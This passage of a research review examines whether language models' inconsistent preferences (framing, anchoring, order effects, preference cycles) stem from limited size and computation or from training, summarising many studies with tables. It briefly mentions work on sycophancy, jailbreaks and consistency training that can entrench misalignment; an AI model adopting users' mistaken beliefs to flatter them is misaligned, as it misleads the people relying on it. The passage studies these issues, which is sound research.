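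*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) also found that longer reasoning had no consistent effect. It used 285 prompts at several effort settings to test whether models put protecting a particular subject ahead of comparing the physical consequences of two actions. This behaviour was less common at higher effort in several models, but not all. Inserting reasoning that favoured protection made it more likely. Extra reasoning can therefore strengthen or weaken a tendency, depending on what the reasoning contains.

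### More information about the options

A model can also receive more text to read instead of more room to reason. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* tested this with variations on the outbreak problem. Before choosing, the model could open up to two, three or four of seven cards about the options, covering matters such as cost, timing and side effects. Each of the four topics appeared under gain and loss wording. The table shows the framing gap between the two wordings, in percentage points:

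| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

The large drop from no cards to two has at least two explanations that don't involve better understanding. First, the format of the conversation changed, because the model answered straight away without cards but chose what to read first when it had them. Second, most of the cards counted against the gamble, for example by listing extra side effects. Models already took the sure option at least 83% of the time under the gain wording, so a push towards that option had most of its effect under the loss wording. This would shrink the gap even if the models were as sensitive to wording as before.

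From two cards to four, with the format unchanged, the gap fell by 7 to 13 points in four models but grew by 8 in Qwen3 and by 30 in GPT-4o-mini. The prompts were short, so the size of the context window can't explain this. A simple lack of information can't explain it either, because the gap should then have kept shrinking as the models read more. However, the models chose their own cards, so a higher card limit also changed which facts they saw.

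Most of the remaining gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from a single case, the outbreak worded as 400 certain deaths. With cards, GPT-4.1 took the sure option in 73% of runs in this case and GPT-4o in 66%, while both took it in at least 96.7% of runs in every other case. This wording closely resembles the famous problem, so the models may have followed a learned pattern like the one Bose's experiment suggests. The explicit mention of deaths could also have caused the lower rates.

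### Long conversations and unrelated load

If a shortage of capacity makes a model's preferences inconsistent, giving the model unrelated work as well should make them more inconsistent. Most experiments that add unrelated work measure accuracy rather than preferences, but they help to show which kinds of work affect performance.

Irrelevant text alone often does little harm. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, added 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text to multiple-choice prompts, and accuracy changed by between −8.5 and +2.5 percentage points across three models and two tasks. Adding more options caused losses in accuracy that the irrelevant text did not. With 160 options, picking a winner from each of several small groups and then comparing the winners raised accuracy by about 20 points. Step-by-step reasoning also improved accuracy but left the models' preference for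 early options largely unchanged.

Long texts reduce accuracy more when the model has to find something in them. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that accuracy fell as texts grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and that models used evidence in the middle of the text least.

In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, keeping the problem fixed and changing only its presentation. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 88% to 82% when the models also had to count keywords. It fell from 90% to 55% when the sentences of several problems were mixed together, even though the prompt contained the same sentences. The order of the information can therefore affect accuracy more than the amount.

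Giving a model a second task adds both text to its context and work for it to do, so an experiment has to separate the two effects. Emura and Sugawara (2026) did this in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* by inserting sums between the words of a sentence. They told the model either to ignore the sums or to solve them, and then asked a question about the sentence. Some sentences were implausible, such as one in which a cocktail blends a bartender. GPT-4o made more errors on implausible sentences when it solved the sums than when it ignored them. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 generally did about as badly in both conditions, so the presence of the sums was enough to cause their errors.

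The same design would work for forced choices. If preference cycles increased when the model solved the sums but not when it ignored them, that would be evidence that competition for computation contributes to the cycles. Load can affect framing, at least in people. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) found larger framing effects after a complex conversation than after a simple one for two of the three kinds of framing tested.

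Asking all the questions in one conversation lets the model see its earlier answers. This could reduce cycles among near-ties, since the model could keep to a ranking it had already given. But earlier parts of a conversation can also change later answers. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) looked at questions that came up more than once across 100 conversations and found that Llama 3.1 sometimes answered the same question differently depending on what came before. This happened more often when the conversation stayed on one topic. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), reading also shifted models' stated beliefs slightly, and the shifts were larger after longer and more coherent material. These results suggest that models were responding to the content of what they had read, because if capacity were the main problem, disconnected material should have at least as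 large an effect as coherent material.

### How the results fit together

Reasoning appears to help with the value ladders and not with anchoring, but the two tests are sensitive to different kinds of error. Kraishan averages ten answers to each version of a scenario, which cancels out most random variation and leaves any consistent bias. The ladder score counts a curve as a failure if even one of its seven steps is out of place, so it is very sensitive to random errors. Suppose an anchor raises all of a model's estimates by two points, and misreadings raise or lower individual estimates by one. Reasoning that corrected the misreadings would put the steps of a ladder in the right order but leave the anchor's effect unchanged.

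Differences between models also account for part of the contrast. Apart from GPT-5.4, the models in the ladder study gained little or nothing from reasoning, which agrees with Kraishan's results. The amount of reasoning explains less of it, since GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens and GPT-5.4 had at most 200. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) found that models trained for reasoning are less sensitive to framing than conversational ones, but the two groups differ in training as well as computation.

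More computation corrects a mistake only if the model checks for it. An anchor may persist because the model treats it as a clue to the answer, and longer reasoning may not give the model a reason to ignore that clue. Longer reasoning may also fail to remove a framing effect that comes from a learned association between talk of failure and cautious advice.

Even with the gains on the ladders, training is at least as plausible an explanation for GPT-5.4 Standard's low monotonicity score as a shortage of computation. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 41.3% and got 99.0% of the direct comparisons right. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, also without reasoning, scored 79.5% and got 98.6% right. A model can therefore answer without reasoning, order the steps almost as accurately and have far fewer falls in its curves, so the gains don't show that the lack of reasoning made the earlier inconsistency unavoidable.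 Because the two models are different networks, the comparison doesn't prove that other weights would have made GPT-5.4 more consistent.

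## Changing the training while holding size and computation fixed

Training the same network in two ways tests more directly whether other weights would make it more consistent. This is the strongest test of whether an inconsistency is contingent, because the network's size and computation stay fixed. Both versions must use the same amount of computation for each answer, and the consistent one must choose at least as well as the other. Failing to train a more consistent version proves little, because the training method may be at fault.

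### What post-training adds

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. One test was for the certainty effect, as when someone prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Dividing both probabilities by four shouldn't change the choice, so no expected utility function fits both answers. The bias score is how much more often a model takes the $3,000 option when it is certain than when it isn't. Instruction tuning raised the score from 0.03 to 0.29 in Mistral 7B and from 0.09 to 0.17 in T5.

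The base models' low scores are weak evidence of consistency, since a model that picked gambles at random would score zero. The researchers also read the base models' answers from probabilities but the tuned models' answers from generated text, the same mismatch as in the value-ladder study.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed the 7-billion-parameter network Olmo 3 through its training. They gave it each of 4,442 requests, such as "Choose a random number", 30 times directly and once in each of 30 everyday scenarios, such as picking a number for a raffle ticket. They then checked whether dominant answers, those that made up more than 65% of the direct replies, persisted in the scenarios.

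| Version of Olmo 3 | Dominant answer persists | Dominant answer depends on wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After instruction tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all post-training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

The last column increases partly because the model repeats itself more and so has more dominant answers. But the share of dominant answers that depended on wording also rose, from 45% to 76%. The size of the network didn't change, so it can't explain the increase.

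The base model, for example, always chose the number 1. After instruction tuning, the model chose 42 in 73% of direct replies but in only 13% of the scenarios. The tuning data includes a reply that offers 42 to someone who asked for a random number. Vo and colleagues could trace only a small fraction of the dominant answers to a single tuning example. Some changes between scenarios may be sensible, since the best butterfly for a birthday invitation may not be the best for another purpose.

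They then trained the instruction-tuned model further on 60 of the requests, pairing each with many different valid answers. Across all 4,442 requests, wording-dependent answers fell from 25.0% to 14.7%, and benchmark results barely changed. The drop came mainly from the model becoming less repetitive, since about 70% of its dominant answers depended on wording both before and after the extra training. It is therefore not strong evidence that the inconsistency was contingent.

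### Repeating the same training

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effects of pretraining, instruction data and chance. They tested OLMo-7B and T5-11B for 32 biases, including framing and anchoring. Each bias score compares answers to a neutral prompt with answers to a prompt designed to trigger the bias. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the answers moved in the expected direction.

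To measure the effect of chance, the researchers tuned each model three times on its own instruction data, changing only the random seed, which affects the order of the training examples and the starting values of the weights being trained. To save computation, they used LoRA, a method that trains a set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

The next step was cross-tuning, in which they trained each model on the other's instruction data. OLMo's data, Tulu-2, consists of conversations, while T5's data, Flan, combines more than a thousand language tasks. With three seeds for each combination, this produced 12 models. Their framing scores were:

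| Model and instruction data | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| OLMo, Flan | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| T5, Flan | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| T5, Tulu-2 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

On average, swapping the instruction data made little difference to either model. The variation between seeds is better evidence of whether the framing effect is forced. T5 tuned on Flan scored 0.29 with one seed and −0.06 with another, too close to zero to count as a bias by the researchers' threshold. Both versions scored 51% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The same network, with the same data and computation, can therefore have a clear framing effect or no measurable one with the same MMLU score.

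This is good but not conclusive evidence that the effect is contingent. MMLU doesn't measure how well a model makes the choices in the framing test, and a model could also score near zero on that test by ignoring most of the information in the prompts.

### Grouping models by their biases

To compare the overall patterns, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. They then grouped the models either by pretrained network or by instruction data:

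| Grouping | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained network | 1.18 | 1.33 | 0.104 |
| Instruction data | 1.24 | 1.28 | 0.028 |
| Random | 1.25 | 1.27 | 0.014 |

The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are compact and far apart. Using scores for individual scenarios instead, a clustering algorithm given no information about the models' origins grouped the models by pretrained network, with two exceptions. Pretraining therefore had more influence than instruction data, although the groups still overlapped heavily, with a silhouette score of 0.104.

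The same pattern appeared in six models that other groups had built from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The silhouette score was 0.096 when the models were grouped by pretrained network and 0.014 when they were grouped by instruction data. But there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even the best grouping would come up by chance 10% of the time.

Tuning can also have a larger effect than the averages show. The original Flan-T5, which was fully fine-tuned on a much larger version of Flan, has a framing score of 0.44. That is four times the average for the researchers' own Flan-tuned T5 versions, and higher than the original tuned OLMo's 0.35. Changing how T5 was tuned moved its framing score almost as much as switching to OLMo did.

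### Why "from pretraining" doesn't mean "forced"

OLMo and T5 differ in size, architecture and pretraining text, so we can't tell from the clustering which of these caused their different biases. Even if the text alone caused the difference, the network's size wouldn't force the bias. Pretraining is part of training, and a different pretraining run might produce a network of the same size without it.

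Testing this requires models that differ only in their pretraining. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied such models, but it measured social stereotypes instead of inconsistent preferences. Its score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which a model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence than to its opposite. Across ten pretraining runs of a 410-million-parameter model with different random seeds, the overall score on one benchmark varied by 3.9 percentage points, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4 points.

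They also compared 25 mixtures of pretraining text in models with a billion parameters. The patterns of bias were broadly similar across mixtures, but some types of bias changed noticeably. A bias that appears in every run may still come from text that all the runs share. In support of this, models favoured a stereotype more strongly when its words occurred together more often in the pretraining text. The same design could show whether framing effects and preference cycles also vary between pretraining runs.

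### Reasoning and conversational models

Ge and colleagues compared how 20 models and 360 people chose between gambles, such as a guaranteed 3,500 or an 80% chance of 5,000. They reversed the order of the options, turned gains into losses and asked for different kinds of explanation. In some prompts, they replaced the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs.

The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made nearly the same choices in both orders, while the order strongly affected conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat. The reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 to 1.00 with those of a chooser who always maximises expected payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for the conversational models and 0.14 for people. Even so, people were closer to the reasoning models than to the conversational ones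 in how little order and framing affected them.

The paper also reports that reasoning models were nearly unaffected by gain and loss framing, but this comparison doesn't test framing in the strict sense because the two versions have different outcomes. The loss version offers a certain loss of 3,500 or an 80% chance of losing 5,000. Someone who maximises the expected payoff would gamble on the gains and accept the certain loss. Someone who dislikes risk might take the certain option both times, which is coherent but would get the lowest possible consistency score. The framing result therefore mostly shows how close the models are to maximising the expected payoff. The order result doesn't have this problem, though it rests on only three basic pairs of gambles.

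A shortage of context probably doesn't explain the conversational models' difficulties. A list of 100 payoffs takes up a small fraction of the context window, and many models chose better with 100 payoffs than with 20.

### Mathematical training or longer answers?

In three pairs of open models, the two versions are the same size but trained differently. Qwen2.5-7B has a conversational version and a mathematical one, while Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B each have a conversational version and a "thinking" one. In every pair, the version trained for mathematics or reasoning belongs to the more consistent group. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key factor in consistency.

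However, the thinking versions also generate reasoning tokens, so the comparison holds size fixed but not computation. The comparison alone can't show that the conversational models' order effects are contingent.

The Olmo pair suggests that training on reasoning isn't enough to keep a network out of the conversational group. Olmo's developers started the conversational version from a network they had already tuned for reasoning, yet it still ended up in that group. The later tuning may have overwritten what the network had learned about gambles, or it may only have stopped the network from reasoning before it answered.

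Longer answers aren't enough either. When Ge and colleagues asked for a one-sentence explanation, most models came closer to maximising the expected payoff, but asking for a mathematical explanation often helped less. The prompts asked for a choice "plus" an explanation, so many models may have chosen before explaining, in which case the explanation couldn't have improved the choice.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, had ten models compare summaries with and without step-by-step reasoning. They measured how often the choices among five summaries were free of cycles. Random answers would be free of cycles 12% of the time. Reasoning lowered the rate in all ten models, for example from 91% to 65% in Llama 3 8B and from 95% to 74% in Gemma 2 9B. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models applied different standards in different comparisons. Random variation in the reasoning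 could also have contributed.

Those ten models came out before training for reasoning became common. In newer models, turning reasoning on has had mixed effects. It helped GPT-5.4 on the value ladders but didn't reliably reduce the biases Kraishan measured. The best explanation for the open pairs is probably that training teaches a model to make good use of extra computation. Blocking the thinking versions' reasoning tokens would test this directly. If their choices stayed consistent, the conversational versions' order effects would be avoidable even with the smaller budget.

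### Training on consistent comparisons

Liu and colleagues also trained a model to be more consistent. They started with people's comparisons of summaries and reversed 10% of the labels at random to imitate mistakes. Their method, REPAIR, ranks the summaries by their wins minus their losses, divided by the number of comparisons. It then generates new comparisons from this ranking, with each pair in both orders, so the training data contain no cycles or order effects. A second version adds questions that reverse the relation, such as asking which summary is worse.

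They tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on each data set and tested it on 200 new cases:

| Training data | Agreement with people | Sets of five without a cycle | Same choice in both orders | Consistent answers to reversed questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Comparisons with errors | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| REPAIR | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
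| REPAIR with reversed questions | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

This comes close to the ideal retraining experiment. The network stayed the same size, but it produced fewer cycles and order effects, and its choices agreed with people's more often. A network of this size can therefore reach the original accuracy with less inconsistency. Most of the improvement came from training on the comparisons with errors, so practice on the task mattered more than removing contradictions from the data.

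The improvement didn't extend to reversed questions until Liu and colleagues trained the model on them. That training lowered each of the other three measures by less than one point. The researchers suggest that the extra questions distracted the model, but differences this small on 200 cases could easily be chance.

### Training away the effects of wording

Later work often trains a model to respond in the same way to different versions of a prompt. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines consistency training as minimising the average of

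d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂)),

where x is a prompt, τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of altering it, f is the model's output or internal state, and d measures the difference. This formula doesn't measure the quality of the answers. A model that replied "7" to every prompt would minimise it, so researchers need another way to preserve quality.

One way to change the training is to use the model's own answers. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer prompts containing an irrelevant cue, such as a leading question, as it would answer them without the cue. The model became less sensitive to such cues. The paper argues that using the model's current answers avoids the loss of ability that can come from training on outdated ones.

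*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) takes a majority vote over a model's answers to different wordings of a question and trains the model towards the winning answer. Across 11 data sets, answers to different wordings agreed more often and average accuracy rose. The gains extended to wordings and data sets that weren't used in training. This is strong evidence that much of the original sensitivity to wording was contingent, because the questions had right answers and the models answered more of them correctly. The evidence from VALIGN is weaker because it had no such test of accuracy.

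*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes other approaches, such as adding more wordings to the training data or training the model to give equivalent prompts similar hidden states. It cites evidence that, by default, models' hidden states group prompts by wording rather than meaning. This could plausibly lead a network to treat two equivalent descriptions differently even when it is large enough to treat them alike.

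### Training away order effects

Researchers have also trained models that judge pairs of answers to be less sensitive to order. *J1* (2025) compared two ways of training an 8-billion-parameter judge. One used examples in both orders, and the other rewarded the judge for giving consistent verdicts:

| Training | Verdicts that change with order | Correct in both orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both orders, PPE benchmark | 36.8% | 39.1% |
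| Consistency reward, PPE benchmark | 28.7% | 43.9% |
| Both orders, JudgeBench | 27.7% | 42.0% |
| Consistency reward, JudgeBench | 26.0% | 45.4% |

More than a quarter of the verdicts still changed with the order of the answers, but the remaining order effects may have been avoidable. Another judge in the same paper was trained to score each answer separately, so order could not affect its verdicts. It was correct in both orders more often than the judges that compared pairs. But that measure favours consistent judges, and scoring two answers separately takes two runs of the model.

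*J4R* (2025) trains a judge on both orders of a pair together, so that training treats them as the same problem. This improved both consistency and accuracy. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that changing the order shifted one 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy by 46.2 percentage points, while the paper's own judge stayed stable. The two judges were trained differently in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

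### Side effects of consistency training

Training against one kind of inconsistency can reduce another, but the effect depends on the method. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* that training a model to resist disguised harmful requests also made it less likely to adopt users' mistaken beliefs, but some methods made other problems worse. These results concern safety failures, so they don't show whether training against order effects would also reduce framing effects or preference cycles.

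Consistency training can also strengthen a model's existing fault, as the title of *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* indicates. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer under seven of ten wordings of a question. Training it towards the majority answer would remove the framing effect by making the model wrong under all ten. The model would be consistent but less accurate, so the retraining wouldn't show that the original inconsistency was contingent.

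## Comparing small and large models: does coherence grow with scale?

A comparison of small and large models should keep training the same, but developers rarely change only the size. Their larger models are often newer too, with more training text and different post-training. If the larger models are less inconsistent, limited resources may explain the smaller models' inconsistency, but any of these other differences could also be the reason.

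### One scale of values for each model

The main evidence that coherence grows with scale comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who gave 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones forced choices between pairs of outcomes. The outcomes range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. The team usually sent each prompt ten times at temperature 1 and combined the answers from both orders of a pair into one win rate.

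They then tried to explain each model's win rates with a single scale of values. Their formula, known as a Thurstonian model, treats the value of an outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ². The predicted win rate is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the slow train has a mean value of 1 and the fast train a mean of 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the slow train should win 84% of the time.

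The prediction is above 50% whenever x has the higher mean, so the fitted values can never form a cycle. If a model's choices form a cycle, at least one of them contradicts the predictions. The variances can differ between outcomes, so the formula doesn't impose strong stochastic transitivity. It can fit a traveller who nearly always takes a €39 slow train over a €40 one but only slightly prefers either to a fast train.

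Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted values on comparisons they had left out of the fit. The values predicted the models' majority choices more accurately as scale increased, where scale means accuracy on MMLU, not the number of parameters. The researchers also drew random sets of three outcomes and estimated how often a model's choices among them formed a cycle. This rate fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for random choices.

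Two other results show the same trend. A chooser that maximises expected utility values a lottery at the average value of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Models with higher MMLU scores came closer to this rule. This also held when models had to judge the probabilities themselves, with a correlation of −0.68 between MMLU score and departure from the rule.

The researchers also tried to estimate each outcome's value from the network's hidden states with a simple linear formula, called a probe. In larger models, the probe predicted choices almost as well as the values fitted to the choices themselves. A model that chose by fixed scores like these would have no cycles in its win rates.

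### Fewer cycles or firmer choices?

The larger models were also more decisive, with win rates further from 50% on average. Decisiveness alone reduces cycles, because a model that follows one ranking more reliably produces fewer of them by chance.

Firmer choices also make the fitted values look more accurate. Suppose a model's true win rate for a pair is 55% and a researcher collects 20 answers. Even someone who knew that rate would predict the majority answer correctly only about 70% of the time, excluding ties. At 90%, they would almost never be wrong.

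The low cycle rate in the largest models still shows that they rank these outcomes fairly consistently. A model with a firm preference on every pair but no overall ranking would form cycles in about a quarter of its triples, however steady its answers were. The trend doesn't show whether smaller models lack a ranking or just follow one less firmly. To find out, researchers could compare each model's cycles with the number that a single noisy ranking would produce at the same level of decisiveness.

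A firm answer to a forced choice may not reflect a firm preference either. In Mazeika and colleagues' data, GPT-4o appeared to value lives in some countries far above lives in others. But Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that when other researchers added a neutral option to such choices, GPT-4o picked it in every comparison.

### Models that carry out the task they choose

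Choices between imaginary outcomes have no consequences for the model. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. The tasks were questions like those on Quora in one experiment, and pieces of professional work from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, in another. The researchers stopped the professional work after 300 tokens to save money, but the models didn't know this when they chose.

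The measure of scale was the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a capability score that ranged from 12 for Llama 3.1 8B to 57 for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On questions, this score had a correlation of −0.67 with the logarithm of the cycle rate, so more capable models tended to have fewer cycles.

Each pair of tasks appeared in only one order, chosen at random, so order effects directly affected the cycle count. A model that always picked the first task would have cycles in about a quarter of its triples. Some models had order effects strong enough to matter. The researchers estimated that Llama 3.3 70B would pick the first of two equally attractive tasks about 257 times as often as the second.

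They therefore repeated the analysis without the models that would pick the same position at least 76% of the time when the tasks were equally attractive. On questions, this left 14 models and a correlation of −0.60. On professional work, it left 13 models and a correlation of −0.25, which chance could easily produce. But with so few models, the 95% confidence interval for professional work runs from about −0.70 to 0.35, so the analysis doesn't rule out the trend.

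Wang and colleagues consider the results for all 20 models more representative because they regard a cycle as incoherent whether it comes from position bias or from inconsistent values. That is a fair description of what a user will encounter. It is less helpful for finding causes, because averaging over both orders would remove the cycles that come from position bias and leave those that come from inconsistent values.

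Reasoning could also explain part of the trend. All six models with a score of 23 or less answered without reasoning, while all six with a score of 47 or more could reason first. The models that could reason had much weaker order effects. On professional work, these averaged 101 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, compared with 417 for the other models. The decline in cycles may therefore come partly from extra computation per answer or from training for reasoning.

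The study also can't separate capability from age. A model's release date correlated with its cycle rate on questions at −0.69, about as strongly as its capability score did. Wang and colleagues don't claim that any of their capability measures causes the trend.

More capable models again had stronger preferences, even after the researchers removed the effect of position. The correlation was 0.51 for questions and 0.55 for professional work. Stronger preferences would have a particularly large effect on the cycle count here, because each model answered only once per pair and the noise couldn't average out.

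### Better judgement, more human-like choices

Larger models do less well on some classic questions about preferences. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave twelve models 16 questions that psychologists had designed to reveal biases in people. In each of four families, they compared a large model with a smaller one and an older one:

| Family | Large model | Smaller model | Older model |
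| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Claude | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 2 |
| Gemini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
| Llama | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 70B |

Ten of the questions test beliefs, such as whether a run of heads makes tails more likely. The other six test preferences, such as attitudes to risk. Each model answered each question 100 times. The researchers classified each answer as rational, human-like (matching the usual human error), or "other".

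Larger and newer models answered belief questions more rationally but preference questions less rationally. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash to five and Gemini 1.0 Pro to two. On the six preference questions, Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 2 to one. Across the four families, larger models were significantly less likely than smaller ones to answer preference questions rationally. They also gave more human-like answers, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

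One preference question has two versions. In the first, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. In the second, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both versions offer a total of $1,500 for certain, or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first version and gamble in the second, which is a framing effect. The models saw both versions in the same prompt, so any contradiction between a model's answers can't be due to answering in separate sessions.

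Bini and colleagues' categories don't match consistency exactly. A model that gambles in both versions is consistent, but they classify its answers as "other" because they expect a rational chooser to avoid risk. This probably matters little for the large models, which never gave an "other" answer to this question.

A bigger concern is that the models may have recognised the questions. The prompts kept the psychologists' original wording, and larger models may have learned more about these famous experiments and their results. In Bose's study, naming the experiment produced a human-like framing effect in a model that otherwise showed almost none.

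Another test by Bini and colleagues fits this explanation. They gave the models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings about human errors and told them to avoid those errors. Rational answers to three of the preference questions became about 29 percentage points less common. The researchers suggest that too much information hindered the models, but the summary's content is a more likely cause than its length, because a step-by-step procedure for calculating expected utility also added a lot of text and didn't have this effect.

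Limited capacity is a poor explanation for errors that become more common as models grow, because a larger network can usually compute anything a smaller one can. Bini and colleagues suggest that large models learn human-like preferences from human feedback in post-training, but they haven't tested this. They attribute the improvement on belief questions to more training data and computation, which is plausible because those questions have right answers.

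The study's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and GPT-4o is the newer of the two. Google distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from Gemini 1.5 Pro. The two Llama 3 models are the best pair to compare because they have similar architectures and training data. All twelve models date from 2024 or earlier, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

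The results could be consistent with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models come closer to maximising expected utility, though they also seem to conflict with it. Mazeika and colleagues averaged a model's errors over many lotteries and didn't test whether describing the same money as a gain or a loss changed its choice. A model could value most lotteries sensibly and still follow a familiar human pattern on a famous problem.

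### Errors that vary from run to run

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) use "incoherence" in a different sense. They ask how much of a model's error comes from giving different answers in different runs, as opposed to consistently favouring a wrong one. They divide error into two parts,

error = bias² + variance,

and define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by error. Bias measures how far the average answer is from the right one. Variance measures how much the answers differ from their average. The researchers collected about 30 answers to each question.

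The clearest finding is that errors were more variable on tasks where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. Among runs of the same task, the longer ones also had higher error-incoherence but nearly the same accuracy. This doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes the variation, because a model may reason for longer in runs where its uncertainty is higher. Raising the reasoning budget reduced error-incoherence slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

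The researchers tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, and measured each question's difficulty by the length of the largest model's reasoning. Error-incoherence fell as models grew on easy questions, but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

They also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, but bias shrank faster than variance as network size increased, so error-incoherence rose. In an earlier survey, people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence or by coherence, and the more intelligent ones tended to rank as less coherent. The survey records opinions, so it is weak evidence about how models behave.

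### Why better answers can raise error-incoherence

Error-incoherence can rise even when a model's answers become more consistent. Suppose a model gives one of two answers to a question and is right with probability q. If error is the squared distance between the model's answer and the right one, then bias² is 2(1 − q)² and variance is 2q(1 − q). The total error is 2(1 − q), so error-incoherence equals q.

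| Chance of a right answer | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0% |
| 60% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 60% |
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 90% |

A model that improves from 60% to 90% has less bias and less variance, but its error-incoherence rises by half. The paper's main results use a different formula for error, though the researchers report that the squared version gives similar patterns.

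This arithmetic might explain why the effect of scale depends on question difficulty. Suppose a larger model gets half its answers right on hard questions that a smaller model always gets wrong. Error-incoherence then rises from 0% to 50%. On an easy set of ten questions, the smaller model might be right 80% of the time on nine and always wrong on the tenth. If the larger model is right 99% of the time on those nine but still never right on the tenth, error-incoherence falls from 51% to 8%. The larger model is more accurate in both cases, and its preferences need not be any more or less coherent. Nobody has tested whether this explains the Qwen3 results.

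Graham and colleagues reanalysed the raw data from *The Hot Mess of AI* and found that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend to the one the paper reported. One would expect this if variance falls with size but bias falls faster.

Critics also objected that error-incoherence is not what people usually mean by incoherence. A model with a preference cycle may give the same answers in every run, with no variance. Conversely, the best strategy in a game such as rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, which produces high variance. The measure also requires each question to have a right answer, and most questions about preferences don't.

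In reply, Hägele and colleagues revised their wording to clarify that they study the make-up of errors, not their frequency. They now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and they acknowledge that their method needs well-defined targets. They still think the measure is useful for predicting whether a capable model's failures will look like accidents or like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That may be true, but a study of errors is only indirect evidence about preferences. It is relevant here mainly because long reasoning can come with more variation between runs, which could add noise to a model's choices.

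### Contradictions in newer models

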